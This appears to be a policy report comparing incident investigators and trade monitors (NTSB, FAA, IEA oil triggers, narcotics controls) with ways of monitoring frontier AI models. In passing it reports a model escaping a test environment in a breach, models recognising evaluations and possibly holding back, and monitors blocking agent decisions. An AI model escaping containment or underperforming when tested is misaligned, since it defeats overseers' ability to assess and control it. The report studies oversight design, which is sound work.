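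The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the new software. It was still useful because it put the defect and the promised repair on the public record, where NHTSA could later check the repair against the defect. It also shows how unclear it is when the five-day deadline for manufacturers starts. If Waymo should have recognised a safety defect when its engineers found the cause in October, it filed more than a month late. If the deadline ran from 2 December, when its internal safety board decided on a recall, the delay was only about a week.

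The violations continued, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin district had recorded 23 by late January. A preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote human assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The assistant made the immediate mistake, but the recall had dealt only with the software's tendency to move out of the way. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so a comparison with human driving might have favoured Waymo.

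On 23 January a Waymo taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation within a week, but it took much longer to return to the school bus violations. In November 2026 it opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the known violations had happened after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

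Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If so, later changes may have solved the problem before NHTSA formally asked whether the first change had solved it. At its target pace, the agency will answer that question in the summer of 2027, almost two years after the first known case.

In two other recalls in 2026, Waymo restricted its cars before it had a permanent repair. It tightened its weather limits after finding that the cars might drive into floodwater, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of that recall, and it cut back freeway driving because they might enter closed construction zones. A ban on driving near schools for a few hours a day would have been a similarly narrow measure. Waymo did not adopt one because it thought it had already fixed the fault, and nobody with the power to impose one did so as evidence grew that the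 fault remained.

### A board that can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation of the Austin violations in January 2026. It can inspect vehicles and records and issue subpoenas, but it cannot order a recall or suspend a service. Its investigations end with a finding of probable cause and a set of recommendations.

Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes NHTSA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation the Board addresses to the Secretary. The Secretary must accept the recommendation in full, accept part of it or refuse it, and must give a timetable for anything accepted and detailed reasons for any refusal. The Board publishes the exchange and classifies each response as acceptable or unacceptable. Companies have no duty to reply, though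 many do.

According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the Board has closed. That is a high rate for a body that cannot enforce its recommendations, but it excludes open recommendations, including many that agencies have so far resisted. The table shows the status of recommendations to the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard at the end of 2025.

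| Agency | Closed in 2025, acceptable | Closed in 2025, unacceptable | Still open after an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| All others | 8 | 0 | 14 |
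| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The Board can also prompt changes without a formal recommendation, and it counted 356 such changes in 2025. After a streetcar derailed near Boston in October 2024, investigators could not determine why the operator had passed a double-red signal, because the streetcar had no cameras recording the cab or the track. They explained to the transit authority what such cameras could show, and the authority began installing them throughout its fleet.

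### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA can order airlines to stop flying an aircraft immediately. It used this power on a new airliner, the Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019 after two crashes. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond if the aircraft's automatic controls wrongly pushed the nose down, and it let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis from December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had no rule about what level of risk required a grounding.

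China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the European Union followed a day later. The FAA said on 12 March that it had found no basis for doing the same. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing satellite data on the flight's path and evidence from the wreckage, which suggested similarities between the crashes that might point to a shared cause. Investigators had not established the cause of either crash by then, and Ethiopia's final report did not appear until December 2022.

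The FAA issued the order as a precaution but demanded much stronger evidence before lifting it. The aircraft's flight-control software could repeatedly push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing redesigned it to compare two sensors and to act only once per event. In August 2020 the FAA published the changes it proposed to require and invited public comments. It lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, its airline had to install the new software, separate some wiring, test the sensors and complete a flight without passengers, and pilots needed new training.

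Airlines could read exactly what they had to do to fly the MAX again, but Anthropic had no such list for Fable 5. The comparison is limited because the MAX took 20 months to return, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, and a commercial AI model might be obsolete by then. The FAA also had evidence from two fatal crashes.

The FAA has moved faster since. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737-9 after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day and let them fly again within the month, after inspections. An MD-11 cargo plane crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025, and the FAA grounded that type four days later. It has since lifted the order after a review by Boeing, according to a headline in Transport Topics' *NTSB News Updates*.

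### Why the investigators do not enforce

The NTSB's report on the Portland accident came out on 24 June 2025, more than 17 months after the grounding. It found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The Board blamed Boeing's poor training and supervision of its factory staff, and named ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing cause. If the investigators had worked for the FAA, they would have had to criticize their own employer. Congress removed the Board from the Department of Transportation in 1974 to prevent this kind of conflict of interest, arguing that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" of other agencies.

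The other reason is candour. The NTSB invites companies to take part in its investigations as parties because their engineers know the equipment best. Waymo and the Austin school district are parties to the school-bus investigation. Federal law keeps the Board's reports on probable cause out of lawsuits for damages, so a company can help find the cause with less fear that the Board's conclusion will be used to make it pay. But courts can still hear the underlying facts, and the FAA can still impose penalties.

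The separation is not complete either, because pilots, mechanics and airlines can appeal to the NTSB when the FAA suspends or revokes their certificates. If the FAA has made the suspension immediate, one of the Board's judges must hold a hearing within 30 days, and the full Board must decide any further appeal within 60 days of the original filing. In 2025 the Board received nine petitions arguing that the FAA had been wrong to treat a case as an emergency, and it granted one. Disputes over the shutdown powers proposed for AI would mostly go to ordinary courts, which may know less about the technology.

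The main drawback of the arrangement is that the regulator can delay or refuse good advice. Sometimes it has a respectable reason, since the FAA must weigh what a rule would cost and the Board does not. But delay can also be deadly. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. NTSB investigators told Congress that, in a later simulation, a cockpit system that receives other aircraft's positions would have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The Board had recommended such equipment for years.

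On 7 March 2025, while still investigating the collision, the Board issued two urgent recommendations about the helicopter route near the airport, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The final report, in early 2026, made 50 recommendations. The Board thought a House bill to carry them out fell short, and by late March the bill's sponsors had revised it to require action from the transport and defence departments (NTSB, 2026). *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* (de Vries, 2026) reports that the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was still pressing Congress in July to enact all 50. The Secretary could fix the most urgent fault in days because he had both the Board's advice and the authority to close the airspace. The remaining fixes depended on people who were free not to act, even if they agreed with the Board.

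### Proposals for an AI investigation board

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a similar board for software, a National Algorithms Safety Board, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. CSET's proposed board for AI follows the same model. Since the Hugging Face breach, GovAI and METR have called for independent investigations.

In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a computer security body modelled on the NTSB, with members from government and industry. The board could not issue subpoenas, but Microsoft cooperated with its review of a Chinese group's theft of officials' emails. In its 2024 report, the board severely criticised Microsoft and concluded that the theft had been preventable. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into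 American telephone networks.

That board was set up under an executive order, so a president could dismantle it without Congress. A statute would make an AI board harder to abolish but would not fully protect it. President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before the end of his term. An AI board might have to criticise both the largest technology companies and the government departments that buy from them, so it would need at least fixed terms for its members and its own budget.

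Critics can also object that investigations are too slow, since most of the NTSB's major reports take a year or more and OpenAI shut down the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach within weeks. But the cause of an incident can remain after a model is shut down if later models share the same training methods or the company keeps the same procedures for restarting tests. The NTSB also publishes some findings before its final reports. It issued urgent recommendations 37 days after the Washington collision, and its preliminary account of the Austin school-bus case took 50 days. An AI board could also publish in stages, provided that developers had to preserve the evidence from the start.

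An AI board would find it harder to choose cases than aviation investigators do. Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident, and in 2025 the agency adopted 1,436 reports, most of them on small aircraft. An AI board could not investigate every harmful answer from a chatbot. But a board that took only cases with deaths or huge losses would have missed the Hugging Face breach. A sensible rule might require the board to investigate a few kinds of incident, such as any escape from a test environment that reaches outside systems, and let it choose its other cases.

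The more serious objection is that an AI board would have no regulator to send its recommendations to. The NTSB can work without enforcement powers because the FAA and NHTSA have them and the Secretary must answer within 90 days. No US agency has comparable authority over general-purpose AI models, so a new board would often be advising the companies it had just investigated, and they could ignore it. Congress could require large developers to reply publicly by a fixed deadline and explain any refusal, even before it agreed on a regulator. That would make refusals visible, but the 197 recommendations still open after unacceptable responses show that an agency can reply on time without making the recommended change.

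Congress could instead extend the NTSB's remit to AI incidents, as it did in 2022 for commercial space accidents. The NTSB already investigates AI in cars and has established rules on evidence, who takes part in an investigation, and what is published. But it would have to compete with the companies it investigates to hire most of its AI experts.

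## Monitors of trade in food, oil and narcotics

American accident investigators can address their advice to an agency with power over airlines or carmakers, but international trade monitors must rely on the governments they monitor to carry out any response. The food monitor can only call governments to a meeting. The oil monitor has a treaty that can impose rationing almost automatically, though its members prefer to negotiate. The narcotics monitor can trigger a halt to a country's legal imports of a drug. All three count physical goods, a method that can't be applied to an AI model's abilities.

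### Food: a forum that can only convene

The G20, a group of large economies, set up the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) in 2011, after food prices jumped in 2007–08 and again in 2010. Export bans had made both jumps worse by leaving less grain for other countries. The system focuses on wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. Its participants are the G20 members, Spain and seven other large traders, which together typically account for 80–90% of world production, consumption and trade in these crops, according to Food Security Portal's *AMIS can help global policymakers prepare high food prices*.

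The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) hosts the secretariat. According to an FAO paper on the system's design, experts from the participating countries supply figures on production, stocks, trade, use and prices. The secretariat publishes a market report ten times a year. The figures for stocks are the least reliable. An importer's records can confirm a shipment of wheat, but often only the owner knows how much is in a silo. China, which probably holds about half the world's wheat stocks, keeps the size of its state reserves secret.

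Senior officials from the same countries make up the Rapid Response Forum. In a food crisis they assess the secretariat's analysis, issue statements and try to coordinate government action, FAO explains, but their agreements are not binding. The Forum began without a numerical trigger for meeting. At the founding meeting in September 2011, members asked for experts to discuss what an "abnormal market situation" was and which indicators would show one, according to another FAO paper. A year later, after a severe drought had damaged the American harvest, members consulted one another in Rome and decided that the markets were working and the Forum did not need to meet, reported Feed the Future, a US government programme.

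The Forum held an extraordinary meeting on 5 March 2022, nine days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Both countries took part, according to *Extraordinary Meeting of the AMIS Rapid Response Forum*, from Food Security Portal. The Forum also meets when there is no emergency. *Agricultural Market Information System*, from Rau's IAS, records a twelfth session in Chandigarh, India, in 2023.

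It is hard to show that any of this has restrained export bans. In Food Security Portal's *Amid conflict and climate risks, FAO highlights crucial role of AMIS*, FAO's chief economist, Máximo Torero, credits AMIS with helping to prevent unexpected price rises. But FAO runs the secretariat, and nobody can know which bans governments would have imposed without AMIS. The best evidence for AMIS is that Russia, which banned grain exports after its 2010 drought, did not do so in 2012, when its harvest was poor again. Better information may have helped, although Russia had also just joined the World Trade Organization.

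The later record is less encouraging. Within two weeks of the meeting in March 2022, Russia stopped most grain exports to its partners in the Eurasian Economic Union. India, which is not on the published list of attendees, banned wheat exports in May. In July 2023, about four months after hosting the Forum in Chandigarh, it banned exports of non-basmati white rice. The Forum may have discouraged other governments from restricting exports, but it could not stop a government that feared shortages at home.

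### Oil: a trigger that members avoid

The International Energy Agency (IEA) dates from 1974, when the price of oil had just quadrupled after Arab producers cut supplies. The current version of its founding treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), requires each member to hold oil reserves equal to 90 days of its average net oil imports in the previous calendar year.

The treaty also contains numerical triggers. If the members as a group lose oil supplies equal to 7% of their normal consumption, or can reasonably be expected to, each must cut its consumption by 7% and they must share the available oil. If the loss reaches 12%, the cut rises to 10%. If a single member's consumption would fall by more than 7%, it bears the first 7% itself and the others supply the rest.

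Once the agency's secretariat finds that a loss has reached one of these levels, the measures follow unless members vote to stop them. A committee of members has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report. The Governing Board, on which every member sits, then has 48 hours to meet and 48 more to reject the measures by a special majority. If it does not, members must carry them out within 15 days, so at most 23 days pass between the finding and the response. A member that thinks the secretariat is too slow can request a finding and, if none comes within 72 hours, take its case to the committee.

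Similarly, when the secretariat finds that the loss has fallen below the trigger, the measures lapse unless a special majority votes to keep them.

On paper this connects monitoring to response almost completely, but members have preferred to release oil from their reserves together. They have agreed to do so six times, in 1991, 2005, 2011, twice in 2022 and in 2026. The releases of 2005 and 2011 were about 60 million barrels each, and the two in 2022 totalled about 182 million.

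The treaty's formula helps explain this preference. If supplies fall by 7% and every member cuts consumption by 7%, no gap remains for the reserves to fill. If supplies fall by 10%, consumption still falls by 7% and the reserves cover the other 3%. Most governments would rather release stocks first, but the treaty calls for rationing first, except that a member with more than its required reserves may use the surplus instead of rationing.

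The triggers also depend on the volume of oil lost rather than its price, which is what voters notice. After the Iranian revolution in 1979, the price of oil almost tripled, but the group as a whole lost less than 7% of its supply. A government that relied on the treaty alone could not have responded.

### The oil release of 2026

The largest release followed the outbreak of war in the Middle East on 28 February 2026. Exports through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 million barrels a day in 2025, fell to less than a tenth of their earlier level, according to IEA (2026). On 11 March all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, about a third of their public emergency stocks. The loss may well have met the 7% trigger, though much of the oil normally went to non-members such as China and India. Yet the announcement mentions no compulsory cuts in consumption.

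The decision required every member's consent, so in principle any member could have blocked it. Bloomberg Government's *IEA Proposes Massive Release of Emergency Oil Stockpiles* (2026) reports that Japan had already said it would release oil whatever the others decided. A veto could therefore have reduced the response but not prevented it.

The effect on prices is hard to isolate. Oil had reached almost $120 a barrel earlier that week and then eased, partly because traders expected a release, according to Bloomberg's *IEA to release record 400 million barrels of oil from stockpiles* (2026). On the day of the announcement, the price rose nearly 5% as attacks on ships continued. Pakistan Today's *32 nations agree to release record 400 million barrels of oil* (2026) reports that the release would replace only about 20 days of the lost supply. The price rise does not prove that the release failed,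 since traders had already allowed for it and the war news was getting worse. Earlier releases usually lowered the price by $10 to $20 a barrel, according to Știrile ProTV's *Intervenție istorică pe piața petrolului* (in Romanian), which draws on The Guardian. Those drops are also hard to attribute to the releases, because every release has coincided with a crisis that was itself moving prices.

Members took longer to release the oil than to agree on releasing it. Those in Asia and Oceania planned to make oil available immediately, and those in Europe and the Americas from the end of March (IEA, 2026), but each could choose its own pace after that. By mid-October, seven months after the pledge, they had released about 330 million barrels. The Governing Board then agreed to speed up the rest, including more than 20 million barrels of diesel. Some members had released, or intended to release,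 more than they had promised, so the total would exceed 400 million barrels (Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026)).

The type of oil also mattered. Most of the stocks that members pledged in March were crude, with refined products coming mainly from Europe, the IEA said at the time. By October diesel was in short supply. Governments still held about 1.1 billion barrels in public reserves, including more than 200 million of diesel, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026). A shared delivery schedule with separate targets for diesel might have brought some of that diesel to market sooner.

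### Narcotics: a limit for every country

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) oversees the legal trade in drugs such as morphine. Under the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961), as amended in 1972, a UN council elects the Board's 13 members for their expertise, and they must be impartial. Every year each government estimates how much of each drug its country will need, and the Board examines and confirms the estimates. In 2024 it reviewed and approved more than 3,800 estimates, according to INCB (2025).

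Governments must also report their actual imports and exports within a month of the end of each quarter, and their actual consumption, manufacture and stocks by 30 June of the following year. The Board can use these figures to work out whether a country has received more than its limit. A hypothetical country, for example, might make no morphine itself and begin the year with 40 kg in stock.

| Item | Morphine (kg) |
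|---|---|
| Expected medical and scientific use | 100 |
| Expected use in making other drugs | 20 |
| Amount needed to raise stocks from 40 kg to a planned 50 kg | 10 |
| **Total estimate** | **130** |
| Amount the country has exported to others | 5 |
| **Most that other countries may ship to it** | **135** |

Exporting governments are supposed to check this limit before they approve a shipment. But several exporters can each stay below it and together exceed it. Suppose the returns for the first nine months show that the country has received 143 kg, 8 kg over the limit. Under Article 21, the Board may notify the exporting countries, which must then refuse further morphine exports to that country for the rest of the year.

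The treaty allows two exceptions. The country can file a supplementary estimate that covers both the 8 kg and any further amount it needs, or an exporting government can decide that a shipment is essential for treating the sick. If the country uses the drug as planned, it ends the year with 58 kg in stock instead of 50, and the extra 8 kg comes off its allowance for the next year.

Exports in this example would probably stop for two months at most, because the returns for the third quarter are not due until 31 October. If the country exceeded its limit only in the last quarter, the returns would arrive after the year had ended, too late for a halt. The only consequence would be the deduction from next year's allowance.

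In practice, the Board starts by writing to the countries concerned. According to INCB's report for 2024, the Board contacted 18 countries about possible excess imports or exports in 2023, and only six had replied by November 2024. That passage of the report mentions no halt to exports, and the Board considered the system to be working without major challenges.

Article 14 deals with more serious failures. If the Board has objective reasons to believe that a country is seriously endangering the treaty's aims, it can ask for an explanation or propose consultations, both in confidence. It can then call for remedies, and after that report the matter to other governments and the UN. The last step is to recommend that other countries stop importing drugs from the country, exporting drugs to it, or both. Any decision under the article needs the votes of nine of the Board's 13 members. The country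 may attend the Board's meeting, have its views published with the decision and bring a recommended embargo before the UN's Economic and Social Council.

The Board has never recommended an embargo, according to *The spectre of Article 14* (2023), a study by IDPC, a network of organisations that work on drug policy. Because the early steps are confidential, outsiders cannot count how often the Board has used them. In one known case, in 2000, it invoked Article 14 against Afghanistan, then the world's leading source of illicit opium (United Nations' *Narcotics Control Board Urges Full Support to Afghan Authorities*). In 2018, with the Afghan government's consent, it used a related provision that lets it recommend technical and financial help (UN Information Service). Poppy cultivation fell by 95% only after the Taliban banned it in 2022.

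An embargo would have made little sense in Afghanistan. It stops only legal shipments, so it would have deprived hospitals of painkillers without stopping smugglers. The same would be true in most countries where illegal production is the main concern, so the Board's strongest measure is a poor remedy for many of the failures that could justify it.

### Automatic triggers and discretion

| | Food (AMIS) | Oil (IEA) | Narcotics (INCB) |
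|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trigger | None | Loss of 7% or 12% of normal consumption | Shipments above a country's limit |
| Measure tied to the trigger | None | Compulsory cuts in consumption and sharing of oil | No further exports of the drug to that country that year |
| Who can prevent the measure | Not applicable | The members, by special majority | The Board, by not notifying exporters |
| Usual response | Meetings and statements | Joint release of stocks | Letters and consultations |

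A numerical trigger needs a quantity that people can count the same way everywhere, and data that arrive while there is still time to act. Narcotics meet the first condition well, because a kilogram of morphine is the same in every country and both the exporter and the importer record each shipment. The data are less timely, because returns are not due until months later. The oil treaty deals with delay by allowing action as soon as a loss "can reasonably be expected". That is sensible, but it requires the secretariat to make a forecast, which members can dispute.

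Governments must also be willing to let the measure take effect. A country that reaches its morphine limit loses access to one drug for a few months, and patients in urgent need are exempt. A country subject to the oil trigger must ration fuel for its whole population and perhaps send oil abroad. The oil treaty's procedure is more detailed, but its members have avoided using it for half a century.

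There are also good reasons to prefer discretion. A trigger based on the total amount of oil lost can miss a serious crisis, such as a price shock after a small loss of supply or a shortage of diesel alone. Governments that choose a response together can adapt it to the crisis, and may be more willing to defend it at home. They can also act when losses are below the threshold, as IEA members have done.

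Leaving action to governments' discretion works worst when they disagree or lose interest. AMIS cannot make a government attend the Forum, and the oil pledge of 2026 had no common delivery date. An automatic rule would at least require those who oppose action to stop it.

The most useful number in the oil system is probably the 90 days of reserves that governments must hold before any emergency. Governments could argue in March 2026 about how much to release because this rule had already made them build up reserves. Few would have bought that oil at that week's prices. A fixed rule for preparation and a free choice in the emergency seem to suit governments better than a formula that decides everything, though the emergency decision still needs a deadline for delivery.

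### Late and false reports

Many governments report late even when a treaty requires them to report on time. Only 99 governments, or 46%, sent the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) their annual figures for 2023 by the 30 June 2024 deadline. By November, 53 had still sent nothing, and 42 had sent no quarterly returns on their trade that year. Most of the largest producers, traders and consumers did report, but the Board was concerned about the quality of some figures from major producing countries.

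When a government does not submit estimates, the narcotics treaty lets the Board set them, so governments cannot escape a limit by failing to reply. In 2024, 33 countries operated under limits that the Board had set. A trading partner's records can partly fill a gap in a country's trade figures.

The Board can also use those records to find false ones. If one country reports exporting 30 kg and its customer reports importing 20 kg, the Board asks both to explain. It began such inquiries with 32 countries over their trade in 2023, and 21 had answered by November 2024. The usual explanations were clerical mistakes or confusion about countries that the goods had only passed through. Trade controls seem to deter diversion. For psychotropic drugs, which a related treaty covers, the Board knows of only one recent case of a legal international shipment ending up on the illegal market. Traffickers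 also have less need to steal legal drugs if they can make synthetic ones in their own laboratories.

The oil treaty has a penalty for members that neglect their reserves. When members share oil in an emergency, the formula assumes that each has the stocks it is required to hold. A member with less receives no extra oil to make up the difference, so its own consumers bear the shortage. But this penalty applies only under the compulsory scheme, which members do not use. Outside it, the Governing Board can do little more than make recommendations. Australia fell below the 90-day level in 2012 and stayed below it for years without paying a fine. AMIS has even less power over its members, who never took on a binding duty to report.

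Comparing trade records cannot show whether a country's estimate of its medical need was right. An estimate that is too high leaves room for diversion, while a country whose estimate is too low can stay within its limit even as patients go without pain relief. INCB (2026) reports that the world has enough raw material for morphine and similar painkillers, and that the shortage in many developing countries may be partly due to estimates that do not reflect medical need. In 2023 average consumption of these painkillers in Africa was 42 standard daily doses per million people per day, and the Board regards anything below 100 as very inadequate. The Board can question a government's estimate and publish its own, but it relies largely on that government for information on how many of its people are in pain.

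## How monitoring AI models differs from monitoring commodity trade

Trade monitors can compare this year's barrels or kilograms with last year's because the goods stay the same. AI models have no such unit, and their abilities depend partly on how people test and use them. Other developers also match a model's abilities within months, and anyone who holds a copy can make more. A government that borrowed a trigger for action from the oil or narcotics treaties would have to change both what it measures and how fast it responds.

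### A capability score is not a count

Two customs officers who weigh the same crate of morphine should get the same result, but two teams that test the same AI model may not, because the result depends on how hard they try to draw out its abilities. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by the firm Lyptus Research, which rated models by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that the models complete half the time. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and 10.5 hours with ten million. If a regulator had set a trigger at eight hours, the model would have crossed it only with the larger budget.

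Government testers can also reach verdicts that sound contradictory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, both tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI called it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Both can be right, because AISI measured how long ago closed models had reached the same level, while CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with the best closed models available, which had improved sharply in April. Officials who read only one report might well choose a different response from those who read only the other.

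The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index and expresses comparisons between models as probabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%. A trigger could use the same form, with the tests, tools, number of attempts and token budget specified. It would apply once testers thought a model was, say, 80% likely to exceed a reference model. Testers would have to raise the token budget as prices fell, because attackers could also afford longer runs.

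Some models also show signs of recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document that describes the model's safety tests, records an increase in such signs. In Anthropic's automated alignment tests, larger models showed less misconduct. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where a lower score is better. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions that models' growing awareness of evaluation complicates this result, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (in Chinese). The larger models may just be better at recognising a test.

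This makes a bad test result more informative than a good one for designing a response. If a model breaks into a test network, it has that ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested. If it fails to break in, the testers may have used too small a budget or the model may have held back. One well-documented bad result can therefore be enough to start a temporary restriction. Ending the restriction should require more than one good result, as well as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

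### How fixed thresholds decay

A country's morphine limit means the same thing all year, but the level of capability that a compute threshold in AI law represents rises over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that laws use such numbers because governments often learn what a model can do only after training, whereas a developer knows the size of a training run beforehand.

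*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes a developer C operations to reach today will take C ÷ 6ᵗ operations after t years.

| Time elapsed | Operations needed for the same ability | California's threshold (10²⁶) | EU threshold (10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | At the threshold | Above |
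| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ | Below | Below |

An equally capable model would drop below the EU threshold after about 15 months. For small developers, the compute needed to train such a model may fall more slowly, because many improvements work best in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A technique might make a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A developer with few chips would then get less than the full sixfold gain.

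The decay has already affected the leading models. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ on its own misses capable models and had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* (in Chinese). His second claim is only partly convincing, because the breach also did not meet most of California's conditions on harm. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, though it expects this to catch more of its own models than of most competitors'. At a sixfold annual gain, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about 15 months of progress.

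Lowering a compute threshold also changes whom the law covers. Belfield expected thresholds to rise over time so that they would apply only to a handful of frontier models, which makes sense if the aim is to watch the leading companies. But controlling a particular dangerous ability requires a threshold that falls over time and covers more and smaller developers every year, so a single threshold cannot serve both aims for long.

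Other technical measures have their own problems. The shared thresholds that OpenAI proposed rest partly on perplexity, or pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model. IT之家 reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, while o3 scored 149.

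A threshold can also become outdated because abilities become cheaper to use. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

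At the average rate, an attack that officials dismiss because it needs $1 million of computing would cost about $77,000 after a year and $6,000 after two. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* (in Portuguese) reports that the researchers warn against reading their figures as exact and acknowledge that they pool varied and changing services, while the other technologies have more uniform products. Even with a large margin of error, officials need to set a date for repeating any assessment that relies on high costs.

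### How often the data must arrive

Governments report their narcotics trade every quarter, and the food monitor publishes ten times a year. A quarter is a long time for a new AI ability. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a newly reached score falls by 66% a quarter at first, slowing to 32% a quarter after two years. An annual report could miss most of an important change. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

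AI companies have fresh data. Anthropic measured its oversight of more than 30,000 simultaneous research and engineering agents and calculated that its monitors had blocked about one decision in 47,000, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) (in Spanish). No customs service has records that detailed. But when the company reported in September that 6% of its research computing went to safety work, the figure covered a single week in July, and outsiders could not tell whether that week was typical.

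A reporting rule could combine scheduled and event-triggered reports. Slow-moving quantities, such as the number of chips a company owns, can go into a quarterly return. Capability tests should follow when a training run passes an agreed point, when staff first use a model, or when the company decides to give it new tools. Officials would also need the right to pick a week at random and request the underlying records, because a company choosing the week could pick one that makes it look good.

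### Copies, equivalents and the time left to act

When a country exports a tonne of wheat, it has a tonne less, and the importer's records should show a tonne more. Copying a model leaves the original intact, so regulators cannot find an extra copy by comparing records in this way. A complete list of the companies that hold a model may become incomplete within a day.

The difference matters less while one company controls all access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But AISI explains that after an open-weight release, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, control access or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the model's safeguards.

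Withdrawing a closed model may also fail to contain an ability, because other developers soon release downloadable models that can do the same things. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put these models about three months behind the best public closed models overall. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of the year, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag much higher, near ten months, at the end of 2024.

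Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than they do overall. Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the best open-weight model matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. All of these figures describe the past, and AISI warns that its own estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the jump that closed models made in April.

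Suppose a company releases a closed model with a dangerous new ability, and a downloadable equivalent appears three months later. If the authorities take six months to restrict the first model, they act three months too late to contain the ability. The time they have is the lag minus the time it takes anyone to notice the danger:

*time to decide and enforce < lag − time to detect*

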